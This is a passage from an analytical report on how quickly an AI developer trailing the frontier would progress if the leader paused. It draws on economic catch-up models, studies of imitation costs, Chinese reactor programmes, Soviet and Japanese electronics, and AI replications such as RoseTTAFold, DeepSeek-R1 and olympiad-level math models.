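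Suppose the frontier in the Aghion and Howitt equation grows by 2% a year. One country has a *γ* of 1.01 and an *η* of 0.008, and another has a *γ* of 1 and an *η* of 0.016. Both stay at 80% of the frontier and grow by 2% a year. But with nothing to imitate, the first would grow by 1% a year and the second wouldn't grow at all.

The same is true of AI. Moonshot's scores have risen about as fast as the American frontier, as they would have whether the company depended heavily on American work or could do nearly as well alone.

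### A worked example

The following illustration, which is not taken from these papers, uses a linear version of the catch-up model and measures capability in ECI points. The index has risen by roughly the same number of points each year, as the logarithm of a quantity growing at a constant percentage rate does, so a gap in points can replace the proportional gap in the economists' equations.

The leader gains *g* points a year. The follower's speed, also in points a year, is

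*u* + *k* × gap

where *u* is its own pace and *k* measures how much guidance it gets from each point of the gap. The gap is steady when the follower's speed equals *g*, which happens at

gap = (*g* − *u*) / *k*

At that gap the follower moves at *g*, whatever *u* is. A follower that is slow on its own but gets a lot of guidance can have exactly the same lag as one that is fast on its own but gets little guidance.

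Let *g* be 15 points a year, a round number slightly above Epoch AI's estimate, and let the follower be seven months behind, which makes the gap 15 × 7/12, or 8.75 points. Three followers with own paces of 12, 7.5 and 3 points a year would each stay 8.75 points behind if *k* were 0.34, 0.86 and 1.37 respectively, so their scores would be identical until the leader stopped.

Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the follower's full speed, *u* + *k* × gap. On the first day this is still 15 points a year, and it declines to *u* as the gap closes. Solving the equation gives the time to parity:

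(1/*k*) × ln(*g*/*u*)

Past parity the follower has no guidance, so it takes 15/*u* years to gain another 15 points, which the leader used to gain in a year. The table compares the three followers with a simple extrapolation in which a follower keeps gaining 15 points a year.

| Own pace (points a year) | Time to parity | Time for the next 15 points | Total | Points ahead after a two-year stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
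| Simple extrapolation | 7 months | 1 year | 1.6 years | 21 |
| 12 | 8 months | 1.25 years | 1.9 years | 16 |
| 7.5 | 10 months | 2 years | 2.8 years | 9 |
| 3 | 14 months | 5 years | 6.2 years | 2.5 |

The weakest follower takes less than twice as long as the strongest to reach parity, but four times as long to gain the next 15 points. If *r* is the follower's own pace as a fraction of the leader's old speed, the time to parity is the original lag multiplied by ln(1/*r*)/(1 − *r*), and a further year's progress at the leader's old speed takes the follower 1/*r* years. A follower with a tenth of the leader's speed would reach parity in 18 months and then need ten years for that further progress. The time to parity is less sensitive to *r* because the follower covers much of the distance while it still has a good deal of guidance.

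A forecaster could therefore be nearly right about when the follower reaches parity but wrong by years about what comes after. The middle row is close to the follower's own pace as estimated earlier from Parrack's rough compute ratio, but the models give no reason to prefer 7.5 to 12 or 3.

Even if the leader really stopped, it would take a while to tell which of the three followers we were observing. After seven months, they would be 0.8, 1.9 and 2.7 points short of parity, a spread less than half the width of the 90% interval around Kimi K3's preliminary score. A follower with no pace of its own would never reach parity, but after 15 months it would be within a point of the leader, and on a noisy index it would appear to have caught up. After two years, the differences would be clear.

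### What could reveal it

When a country's lag behind the leader changes over time, its innovation and imitation parameters can be estimated separately. *Innovation, Imitation, and the Nature of Economic Growth* (Attar 2018) does this for 85 countries. Using the equation for *a* given earlier, it fits a straight line to each country's record from 1960 to 2000, plotting next year's productivity relative to the United States against this year's. The slope of the line gives *γ* and its intercept gives *η*. If a country's relative productivity never changed, all its points would fall in the same place, and any line through that place would fit equally well.

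In Attar's results, some of the countries with the best productivity growth had high innovation parameters and low imitation parameters, while others had the reverse. So a follower can perform well through quite different sources of growth. However, the estimates assume that each country's parameters stayed fixed for 40 years, which is hard to believe of countries that industrialised during that time.

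In the linear example, the equivalent evidence would be how quickly the lag returns to its usual length after a disturbance. If a failed training run added a few months to the lag, the follower with an own pace of 12 would take two years to make up half of them, because it gains little from being further behind. The follower with an own pace of 3 would take six months. A quick recovery would therefore suggest that the follower depends on the leader.

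A change in the leader's speed would also help. If the leader accelerated from 10 points a year to 15, the steady gap would triple for a follower whose own pace is 7.5, but grow by only about 70% for one whose own pace is 3. Restricting a follower's access to the leader's models would be a more direct test, since it should lower *k*. Measured costs of imitation in other industries give some idea of how large *k* might be. AI has only a few years of scores, and their errors are large compared with the gap, so nobody can yet estimate these parameters with much confidence.

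### The value of knowing that a thing can be done

The linear model represents guidance as a number of points a year, without describing how it helps. One way it helps is by showing a team when to persist. Nelson and Phelps describe something similar among American farmers. Better-educated farmers could judge new techniques for themselves, while less-educated farmers were prudent to wait until their educated friends had used them successfully.

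Imagine a research team that gives a new approach a 30% chance of working. Even if the approach does work, any one attempt has only a 40% chance of showing it, because the team may choose the wrong settings or have a bug in its code. After *n* failed attempts, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the approach works at

0.3 × 0.6ⁿ / (0.3 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.7)

One failure lowers the probability that the approach works from 30% to about 20%, a second lowers it to 13%, and a third to 8.5%. A working approach has a 40% chance of succeeding on each attempt, so the fourth attempt has about a 3.4% chance of success. If success is worth 20 times the cost of an attempt, the third attempt was just worth making, and the fourth isn't. A sensible team gives up after three failures, although an approach that works would fail three times in a row about 22% of the time.

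A team that has seen a leader succeed with the same approach has no reason to stop after a failure, because each new attempt still has a 40% chance of success. On average, the team needs 2.5 attempts. Unguided teams that work through many such ideas and drop each after three failures would need about 11 attempts per success, mostly because they also try ideas that don't work.

Often the follower knows only that the leader reached the goal, which helps less than knowing the method but is still useful. Suppose there are three independent approaches, each with a 30% chance of working. Knowing that at least one works raises each chance to 46%. If the first approach then fails three times, the chance for each of the others rises to 54%, because something must have worked for the leader. A team that didn't know the leader had succeeded would still give each of the others a 30% chance, and would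 have to consider that the goal might be out of reach.

All this depends on how doubtful the team was at the start. If it had been 90% sure of the approach, three failures would leave it 66% sure, and it would carry on with or without a leader. AI developers may well be that confident about training a larger model on more data, which has worked many times. They would be less confident about a new kind of training that nobody has made work. How much a follower loses at parity therefore depends on how much of the next stage of progress comes from larger models and more data, and how much from new kinds of training.

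### Where the linear model may mislead

The guidance a follower gets from the leader may not be proportional to the gap between them. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares the usual equation with one in which adoption also becomes harder when the leader is very far ahead. The second equation multiplies the catch-up term by *A*/*A*ₗ, the follower's level as a share of the leader's, so catching up is fastest at intermediate distances and a weak follower may fall behind for good. Data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favoured this version. It implied that 27 countries had too little education in 1960 to keep up with productivity growth in the United States, and 22 of them did fall further behind. For a follower only a few months behind the leader, though, the extra factor would probably be close to one and make little difference.

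Proof that something can be done is a more serious exception. A follower may gain almost as much from it when the leader is one month ahead as when the leader is seven months ahead, but nothing at parity. If all guidance worked this way, all three followers in the table would keep moving at 15 points a year until they reached parity after seven months. They would then drop abruptly to their own paces and take 1.25, 2 and 5 years to gain the next 15 points, as before. The date of parity would therefore not help predict when a follower would gain those points.

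A follower's pace may also change once it has no one to follow, because it can move people from imitation to innovation. Benhabib and Spiegel sketch a case in which a country far behind should put all its skilled people into imitation, and one close to the leader should put them all into innovation. Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti (2012), in *Catch-Up and Fall-Back Through Innovation and Imitation*, ask whether some developed countries might prefer to fall back and benefit from the work of innovators. A company in that position is behind partly by choice, so its record would understate how inventive it could be. If the leader stopped, it would have a reason to invest in research it had left to others.

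Compute, talent and AI tools can also raise or lower a follower's own pace during the stop. The middle follower is advancing at 7.5 points a year when it reaches parity. If its pace then grew at a continuous rate of 30% a year, for example because it got more chips or its models did more of the research, the next 15 points would take about 1.6 years instead of two. If its pace shrank at the same rate, those points would take a little over three years.

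A follower's own pace might shrink because ideas get harder to find. Aghion and Howitt's basic model includes a "fishing-out" effect, in which each improvement is harder to make than the one before. They argue that productivity can still grow if a society spends a constant fraction of its resources on research, but in a growing economy that means more research every year. Similarly, ChinaTalk pointed out that each step up in AI capability takes more compute than the last, so even a constant own pace in the table requires more compute or better methods every year.

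## Evidence from other technologies

Once a follower has caught up, its further progress depends on its own pace, which nobody can yet measure in AI. Older industries have longer records, from which economists have measured how much cheaper and quicker it is to copy a product than to develop it first. In a few technologies, a leader also stopped and someone else carried on.

### What it costs to copy a product

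The economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner made the first such measurements in 1981. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they collected figures on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Other firms had already imitated 34 of the products, and for the other 14 the innovating firms estimated what an imitator would need. The cost of imitation covered everything up to the market launch, including applied research, prototypes, factory equipment, marketing and getting round patents. They measured imitation time from when the imitator began its research, not from when the original product came out.

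On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long. For about half the products, the cost ratio was either below 40% or above 90%. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation. In a good share of these cases, the innovator had built up know-how through long experience with similar products, and rivals couldn't get it from a patent. The high imitation costs weren't the result of imitators making a better product.

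Suppose a follower in AI has kept pace with the leader, and that losing guidance slows it to 70% of that speed. In the linear model of the previous section, a follower seven months behind would reach parity in a little over eight months, then need about 17 months to make the next year's worth of progress. That would be a mild slowdown, and there are reasons to think the actual one would be larger.

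One is that the sample consists of products that reached the market. Companies also abandon many projects, which an imitator can skip, but the comparison probably leaves out the cost of those projects. In the earlier example of teams testing doubtful ideas, such dead ends accounted for most of the unguided teams' extra attempts.

The costs also include factories and marketing, which an imitator must pay for too. *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (Mansfield, 1988) breaks down the cost of new products at 50 American firms. Tooling, equipment and the start-up of manufacturing and marketing made up 57%, and research, specifications and prototypes made up the other 43%. If an imitator paid the 57% in full and still spent only 65% of the innovator's total, it would have 8 percentage points left for work that cost the innovator 43, a saving of about four-fifths. Real imitators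 presumably save something on factories and marketing too, so the saving on research is probably between a third and four-fifths. This means that research without a product to copy would cost between one and a half and five times as much. The range is rough because it combines two different samples, but it is probably more relevant to AI than the saving on total cost, since an AI follower has to pay for its own training runs even if it can skip the experiments.

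How much time and money a firm saves by using outside technology also depends on the firm. Mansfield asked 30 American firms and 30 Japanese firms of similar size how much time and money they spent developing products based on outside technology and products based on their own. The Japanese firms took about 25% less time and spent about 50% less money when they used outside technology. The American firms saved very little. When both groups used their own technology, Mansfield found no significant difference between them in time or cost. A company can therefore be better than its rivals at using outside technology without being better at developing its own, so how fast it catches up is a poor guide to how well it would do in the lead.

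### Why copying takes research

A larger survey from Yale University had similar results. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research managers in 130 industries what it would typically cost to duplicate a competitor's innovation, as a percentage of what the competitor had spent on research and development. The table shows the number of industries with each median answer for new manufacturing processes.

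| Kind of process | 50% or less | 51–75% | 76–100% | Over 100%, or not possible in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 6 | 19 | 66 | 36 |
| Major, unpatented | 15 | 55 | 49 | 8 |
| Typical, patented | 17 | 61 | 41 | 8 |
| Typical, unpatented | 51 | 58 | 14 | 4 |

New methods of training AI models are probably closest to major unpatented processes, because companies tend to keep them secret. In 104 of 127 industries, the managers surveyed put the cost of duplicating such a process at 51% to 100% of the original cost, and in most industries they put the time at one to three years. These are impressions, and managers within the same industry disagreed so much that the differences in cost between industries weren't statistically significant. But the 51% to 100% range includes Mansfield's average, and the evidence from both sources suggests that important innovations are not cheap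 to copy.

Levin and colleagues also asked how firms learn about a rival's technology. On a seven-point scale, the managers rated independent research highest, with averages of 4.8 for processes and 5.0 for products. Talking to the innovator's employees was rated lowest, at 3.6. One manager explained that working out what a competitor had done could also help a firm's own research in other areas. The managers thought few firms could do this work, usually three to five for a major innovation.

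In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. A company that has done no research of its own may not understand a published method or see that it matters.

This is the best reason to expect a follower to keep moving after parity. Anyone able to match a frontier AI model within months must employ good researchers, who would still be there after the leader stopped. The follower's own pace is therefore unlikely to be near zero. How fast it would be is harder to say, because absorptive capacity includes the skill of recognising other people's good ideas, and fewer of those would arrive after parity. The ratios don't help much either, because they compare two firms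 that made the same product and so measure the cost of reaching a known target rather than the cost of developing the next product.

### The molten-salt reactor

For that, we need cases in which someone went further after the leader stopped. China's nuclear engineers have provided two.

A molten-salt reactor circulates its fuel in a hot liquid salt that also carries away the heat, whereas most nuclear reactors use solid fuel cooled by water. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran one from 1965 to 1969, first on uranium-235 and then on uranium-233, which other reactors had made from thorium. The laboratory closed it after meeting the experiment's objectives, and the United States concentrated on other designs.

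China took up the idea in January 2011 with a 3 billion yuan ($444 million) research programme, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten-salt reactor cleared for start up*. Xu Hongjie, who led the work at the Shanghai Institute of Applied Physics, credits the American archives. Nuclear Engineering International reported that he told colleagues, "We mastered every technique in the literature – then pushed further." The institute also began working with Oak Ridge in December 2011, according to Physics Today (2015), and Fortune (2015) reported that the US Department of Energy planned a ten-year agreement to help China build a molten-salt reactor.

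The Chinese reactor achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction on 11 October 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten salt reactor achieves conversion of thorium-uranium fuel*. That was 54 years after Oak Ridge stopped but less than 13 years after the Chinese programme began, which is the fairer measure of catching up. Oak Ridge had been faster, taking only about five years from the start of design in 1960, though its engineers had already run a small molten-salt reactor for an aircraft project in 1954. The Chinese reactor is also smaller, with a thermal power of 2 megawatts against more than 7 at Oak Ridge. Some of the delay was regulatory, as the builders reportedly finished in August 2021 and received their operating licence in June 2023. But Xu's team also had to train people and develop suppliers for a technology that had been idle for decades, and nearly 100 Chinese institutions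 took part, according to Power Magazine's *China’s Molten Salt Reactor Reaches Thorium-Uranium Conversion Milestone*.

In October 2024 the Chinese team added thorium to the salt, which Oak Ridge never did. Thorium can't sustain a chain reaction, but when it absorbs neutrons it eventually turns into uranium-233, which can. In November 2025 the institute announced that some of the thorium had been converted. China Daily's *China achieves 1st thorium-to-uranium fuel conversion in molten salt reactor* described this as "preliminary verification", based on measurements of protactinium-233, an intermediate product. The institute hasn't released detailed data. World Nuclear News gives the reactor's conversion ratio as about 0.1, so it makes roughly one new fuel atom for every ten it uses. A reactor would need a ratio of at least one to replace all its own fuel.

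Other claims to have surpassed Oak Ridge are weaker. Xu called refuelling the reactor while it ran a world first, but Oak Ridge's engineers could also add small amounts of uranium to a running reactor. A Taiwanese account, 蕃新聞's *大陸發展下一代核電 全球首座釷基熔鹽實驗堆 2035年前拚百MW示範發電* (2026), reports that the reactor generated electricity in December 2023. But Energy from Thorium (2025), a website that promotes the technology, saw no sign that the team had connected the reactor to equipment that turns heat into electricity. It judged that the design was nearly identical to Oak Ridge's and that the Chinese programme was at essentially the stage the United States had reached in the 1960s.

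Even the use of thorium was partly an American idea. Energy from Thorium points out that Oak Ridge's earliest plans included a small amount of it in the salt, though the Chinese team was the first to carry out this step. The unused plans of a leader that has stopped can therefore help a follower get further than the leader did. AI companies that halted their training runs would have many such plans, and some of them would probably leak.

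The schedule gives a rough comparison of guided and less guided work. In 2015 the Shanghai institute expected to have the 2-megawatt reactor by 2020 and commercial reactors by 2030. That reactor came three years late. As of October 2026, according to 蕃新聞, China planned a 10-megawatt research reactor and then a 100-megawatt demonstration plant by about 2035, so the commercial goal has slipped by at least five years. The main obstacle is that the salt corrodes pipes and vessels at 600 to 700°C, and no laboratory test can show that an alloy will survive decades of this in a power station. The cost of the work beyond parity is hard to estimate because the same state programme has paid for both stages.

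### The pebble-bed reactor

A pebble-bed reactor holds its fuel in thousands of graphite balls about the size of tennis balls, and helium gas carries off the heat. West Germany led the development of these reactors. Its experimental reactor at Jülich ran from 1967 to 1988, and a 300-megawatt power station at Hamm began supplying electricity in 1985. The station had technical and financial trouble, and public opinion had turned against nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The owners closed the station permanently in 1989.

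Here too, China inherited more than documents. Engineers at Tsinghua University in Beijing drew on German research and fuel-making methods. They began building a 10-megawatt test reactor in 1995 and started it in December 2000. It was smaller than the reactor at Jülich, so it showed that they had learned the technology but not that they had matched Germany's best.

China's full-sized plant, at Shidao Bay on the coast of Shandong, took much longer. Construction began in December 2012, and the plant first supplied electricity in December 2021, about four years later than planned. Commercial operation followed in December 2023. It took China 26 years from the start of work on the test reactor to get a pebble-bed plant on the grid. Once China had learned how to build one, it did so faster than Germany, taking nine years compared with about 14 for the German station at Hamm.

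Whether China has overtaken Germany depends on the measure. The Chinese plant produces 210 megawatts of electricity, less than the station at Hamm did, but it has an advantage in safety. Its two smaller reactors should cool down by themselves if all active cooling fails. In 2023 the operators switched off the cooling to test this, and both reactors cooled without intervention, which nobody had shown before in a commercial-scale plant. This idea also came from Germany, where Siemens designed a small modular reactor of this kind in the 1980s but never built it. The Chinese plant follows Siemens's approach closely.

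In both cases, China's engineers did difficult work of their own and got further than the leaders had. But they did little research in directions that nobody had already suggested. The cases are better evidence that a follower can finish what a leader left undone than that it can go much further.

### Copying a leader that keeps moving

The Soviet Union and Japan both set out to follow American electronics companies that never stopped advancing. The Soviet Union fell further behind, but Japan took the lead.

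In the 1960s Soviet institutes built many computers that couldn't run each other's programs. Some were good machines, such as the BESM-6, which Sergei Lebedev's team designed. At the end of the decade the government decided to base a new standard family of computers on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, so that they could run the large library of software already written for IBM computers. Several of the country's leading designers, including Lebedev, opposed the decision.

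The first machines of the new family appeared in the early 1970s, about eight years after the originals. By then IBM had replaced the System/360 with the System/370. Soviet factories began making their version of the System/370 in the late 1970s, again seven or eight years behind. Work on original designs continued, but with less money and fewer people. In the linear model's terms, the Soviet Union had chosen more guidance in exchange for a slower pace of its own. If IBM had stopped in 1970, Soviet engineers would probably have caught up by the end of the decade, but with less capacity to go further than they had when they started.

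Copying in the chip industry was sometimes more literal. The newsletter AI Under Heaven recounts a story from Chris Miller's *Chip War* in which a Soviet bureaucrat handed engineers a smuggled Texas-made microchip and told them to "copy it. One-for-one, without any deviations." Miller argues that this strategy kept the Soviet Union permanently in second place, and some Chinese AI developers now apply that argument to themselves.

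Japan's case concerns DRAM, the chips that serve as a computer's working memory. Intel began selling the first successful DRAM chip in 1970. In 1976 the Japanese government and five companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) started a joint four-year programme to develop methods for later generations of chips. In 1980 Hewlett-Packard reported that the Japanese memory chips it bought failed far less often than the American ones. Japanese companies took most of the market in the following years, and Intel stopped making DRAM in 1985.

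Japanese companies led by making fewer faulty chips and reaching mass production sooner. They didn't have to decide what the next memory chip should be, because everyone knew it would hold four times as much as the last, and IBM engineers had published rules in 1974 for shrinking transistors. Mansfield's data from 1985 fit this account. Japanese firms put about two-thirds of their research money into better processes and one-third into better products, and American firms did the opposite. His econometric results suggested high returns from applied research in Japan but gave no sign that Japanese basic research was particularly effective.

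The American companies kept their lead in microprocessors, where product design mattered more. The Japanese companies did not keep their lead in memory for long, because Samsung of South Korea overtook them in the 1990s by much the same means.

Mansfield found a hint that followers shift their research toward products once they lead. Japanese companies had become the stronger makers of industrial robots, an American invention, and they devoted 65% of their research to products, compared with 39% at American robot makers. Mansfield suggested that other Japanese firms might make the same shift as they became world leaders. His Japanese sample covered about 20% of the country's robot output, but the pattern matches the shift from imitation to innovation in the growth models.

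### What separated the two followers

Miller's explanation is that the Soviet Union and Japan both copied American technology, but Japan also learned the methods behind it and improved them. A Soviet team that reproduced an IBM computer could begin only when IBM had finished it. Japan licensed American technology and studied American products closely, and its engineers used the chipmaking methods they had learned and improved to make a generation of chips that no one had produced yet. If that explanation is right, a follower that works on its own training methods has better prospects than one that mainly reproduces the behaviour of the leader's latest model.

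Customers may have mattered as much. Japanese companies competed with one another and sold to foreign buyers who went elsewhere if the chips failed. Mansfield found that about a third of research projects at Japanese firms began with suggestions from production staff or customers, twice the share at American firms. Soviet factories answered mainly to planners, and customers usually had to take what they were given.

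The two countries also differed in their access to equipment. Western export controls kept the best chip-making machines from the Soviet Union, which had to smuggle them or build inferior ones. Japan could buy American machines, and Nikon and Canon later made excellent ones. Because the two countries differed in all these ways, we can't tell which difference was decisive. Chinese AI companies have competitors and paying customers, as the Japanese chipmakers did, but their access to the best equipment is restricted, as it was for the Soviet ones, so neither precedent fits them well.

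### How far these cases apply to AI

Four cases is a small sample, and we know about them because something notable happened. People rarely cite technologies that a leader gave up and no follower continued. The United States last landed people on the Moon in 1972, and no other country has landed people there. No airline has carried passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003. A list of stopped frontiers drawn up before checking the outcomes would probably include more cases like these and make followers look less persistent.

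On the other hand, there was little demand for the abandoned technologies. Few utilities wanted a molten-salt reactor in 1970 or a pebble-bed reactor in 1990, which explains much of the wait before China began. AI companies have customers and investors now, and their governments consider the technology important, so a follower in AI wouldn't wait forty years to start.

An AI developer seven months behind a paused frontier would also start much closer to it than China did to Oak Ridge. When Oak Ridge shut down its reactor, China had no comparable programme, and Xu's team later had to recreate skills that had largely disappeared. The AI developer would already have trained staff, working models and a supply of chips. The 13 years that China took to match Oak Ridge are therefore almost no help in estimating how soon the developer would catch up.

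A reactor also takes years to build and license, and one design mistake can delay it by most of a decade, whereas AI developers can run many small experiments in a week and release several models a year. The ratios from the imitation studies may carry over to AI better than the dates, but most of those products came from industries where a firm could buy a rival's product and take it apart. A follower can easily query a language model but has difficulty taking it apart unless the developer publishes the weights. AI models already do part of the research on the next generation, which reactors can't do. A follower that reached parity would have such a model, but the history of reactors and memory chips doesn't show how much that would help.

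## How AI developers have repeated results already shown to be possible

AI teams have come close to matching a landmark result within months, sometimes before its developer had explained how it worked. China's engineers, by comparison, needed years to match the reactors they copied. The AI replications are natural experiments in guided work, because a leader shows that something can be done but withholds most of the method, and others then try to match it.

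### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

CASP is a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences before anyone publishes the true shapes. At the fourteenth contest, in late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 finished far ahead of every other entry. DeepMind described five design ideas at the conference. For example, AlphaFold 2 passed information back and forth between the protein's sequence and a map of the distances between its parts, and DeepMind trained the whole network together, from raw sequence to final coordinates. DeepMind did not reveal the exact architecture and training techniques until it published its paper on 15 July 2021.

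RoseTTAFold, from David Baker's group at the University of Washington, appeared the same day. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) report trying many ways of combining the five ideas. A network with two tracks, one for sequence and one for distances, did considerably better than the group's earlier system. The group's own addition, a third track for three-dimensional coordinates, improved it again. The copy took about seven months, and a working version was running in a public test by mid-May.

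*Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates from a chart that RoseTTAFold had an average TM-score of about 80% on the CASP14 proteins, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. The TM-score measures how well a predicted shape matches the real one. Baek's team, which built RoseTTAFold, suspected that hardware had limited its results, because its chips lacked the memory to train on large proteins whole. The team also used far less computation for each prediction. After the database searches, RoseTTAFold took about ten minutes on one chip, while DeepMind had reported using several chips for days.

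RoseTTAFold was a quick copy of AlphaFold 2, but it may not have taken less computation to train. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic), about half the 3 × 10²¹ it estimates for AlphaFold 2. This comparison is shaky. Baek's team trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips, so the estimate implies about 9 trillion operations a second per chip. But the V100 has special circuits for matrix arithmetic that can reach about 125 trillion. If the team used those circuits at 30% of their peak, the rate Epoch AI assumes, RoseTTAFold took about 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly twice as much as AlphaFold 2.

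### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 to do this with reinforcement learning, but it published no recipe and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the release still settled the main uncertainty, whether the approach would work at scale, and that competitors then redirected their efforts to an approach they knew could work. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after o1.

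*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes a fairly simple training method. The model writes 16 answers to each question, a program checks them, and training favours those that score above the group's average. This method used no worked examples of reasoning, and it raised an early version's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 itself went through further stages of training, partly to make its reasoning readable, and scored about the same as o1 on this test.

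The simplicity surprised some people. According to *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), earlier work had mostly relied on searching through trees of possible steps or on models that graded each step. So researchers who knew that o1 worked could still have spent months on the wrong method.

Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculatively guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, assuming OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. Most of this tenfold difference probably comes from the two base models, so it doesn't show how much compute copying saved. R1 started from DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters (the learned numbers it uses for each piece of text) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining alone took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four-fifths of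 R1's total. DeepSeek would have had to pretrain a base model whether or not o1 existed.

DeepSeek may also have had more guidance than just the news that o1 existed. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they didn't add them deliberately. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking o1's hidden reasoning.

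The four months are counted from o1's announcement, but OpenAI had probably finished the model some time earlier. The delay also depends on which developer is copying. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would fit a company whose capabilities were already close to OpenAI's.

### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

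In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. Olympiad solutions are proofs, so a program can't grade them just by checking the final answer, as it could when DeepSeek trained R1. In November DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which also solved five of the six problems and is open-weight (anyone can download its parameters).

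*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls DeepMind's result "an existence proof" that language models can check complex proofs. The team still had to work out how to train one to do this. They first trained a verifier to find errors in proofs and score the proofs, using examples that mathematicians had marked. A verifier can give a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors, so they trained another model to check its criticisms. They then used the verifier to provide the reward for training a model that writes proofs. As the proofs improved, the team ran the verifier many times on each one to label new training data, and in the last two rounds this replaced human marking entirely.

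DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs for each olympiad problem, checked every proof 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. DeepSeek's own experts marked the results four months after the problems became public, so this was a weaker test than sitting the competition.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter test a year later, when they entered a system built on NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3 Ultra in the 2026 olympiad. Official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for gold, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The whole run took about 4,800 hours of chip time. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports full marks on the same problems for Moonshot's Kimi K3, with software that organises repeated rounds of solving and review. Google, the leader, had meanwhile used its Aletheia agent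 to take Deep Think from olympiad problems to research mathematics, as Moshkov and colleagues note.

| Target and copy | What was public | Time | Training compute of copy and original | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, RoseTTAFold | Five design ideas | 7 months | 1.4 × 10²¹ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, both uncertain | About 80% against 90% |
| o1, DeepSeek-R1 | A working product and the general approach | 4 months | 4 × 10²⁴ and, speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Level in competition mathematics |
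| IMO 2025 gold, DeepSeekMath-V2 | The result, the proofs and little about training | 4 months | No good basis for comparison | Five problems each |

### What a follower learns from, and what would remain

The three copies drew on several kinds of guidance, and a stop would affect each differently. The table covers the case where the leader has ended research and training but still sells its existing models.

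| Channel | After the stop | Beyond parity |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of possibility | Remains for every level the leader has shown | None |
| Partial knowledge of the method | Remains, and leaks may add to it | Helps if the same methods go further |
| Model outputs | Available while the models stay on sale, and answers already collected remain | Little help, except in fields where the old leader is still stronger |
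| Tested efficiency gains | Remain, but no new ones arrive | Still make every training run cheaper |
| Cheaper datasets and training environments | Remain, and may get cheaper still | Help until models have mastered them |
| People who change employer | Perhaps more of them, if the leader cuts research jobs | Help through their skills and untried ideas |

Of a follower's advantages, only the proof that a result is possible disappears completely once the follower catches up. Knowledge of a method can take it well past the company that invented the method. Google published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google, as Arbel and Tokson point out. This case shows that borrowed methods can support new work, but it doesn't show what happens after a leader stops, because Google kept working throughout.

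The repeated olympiad results show how training data comes to need less human work. Shao's team needed mathematicians to mark proofs. Six months later, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeekMath-V2 instead in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*. They fine-tuned a much smaller model on about 338,000 examples from another DeepSeek model, then gave it 200 steps of reinforcement learning. With repeated checking and revision, it scored 35 points on the 2025 olympiad problems, just enough for gold that year; without them, it fell short. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with just 4 billion parameters, which learned its style of proof from DeepSeekMath-V2, comes near Gemini 3 Pro at writing proofs. Moshkov's team has since publicly released about 415,000 training examples. These models and datasets make olympiad-level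 mathematics much easier to reach, but training for harder mathematics would need new problems and better marking.

Researchers move both to and from the leading developers, taking their knowledge with them. The leaders currently pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A long pause could change that if the leaders needed fewer researchers. Those who left would know which experiments had failed and what the leaders had planned to try next, which competitors could not learn as directly from a model's answers.

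Leading developers also learn from followers. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up special teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques. A leader that resumed after a long pause could therefore use other developers' work to catch up.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

When DeepSeek released R1, it ran a clear test of whether training on a stronger model's answers limits a follower to that model's level. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen models, which were smaller than R1, on about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME 2024 and MATH (both sets of competition math problems) and on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

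| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
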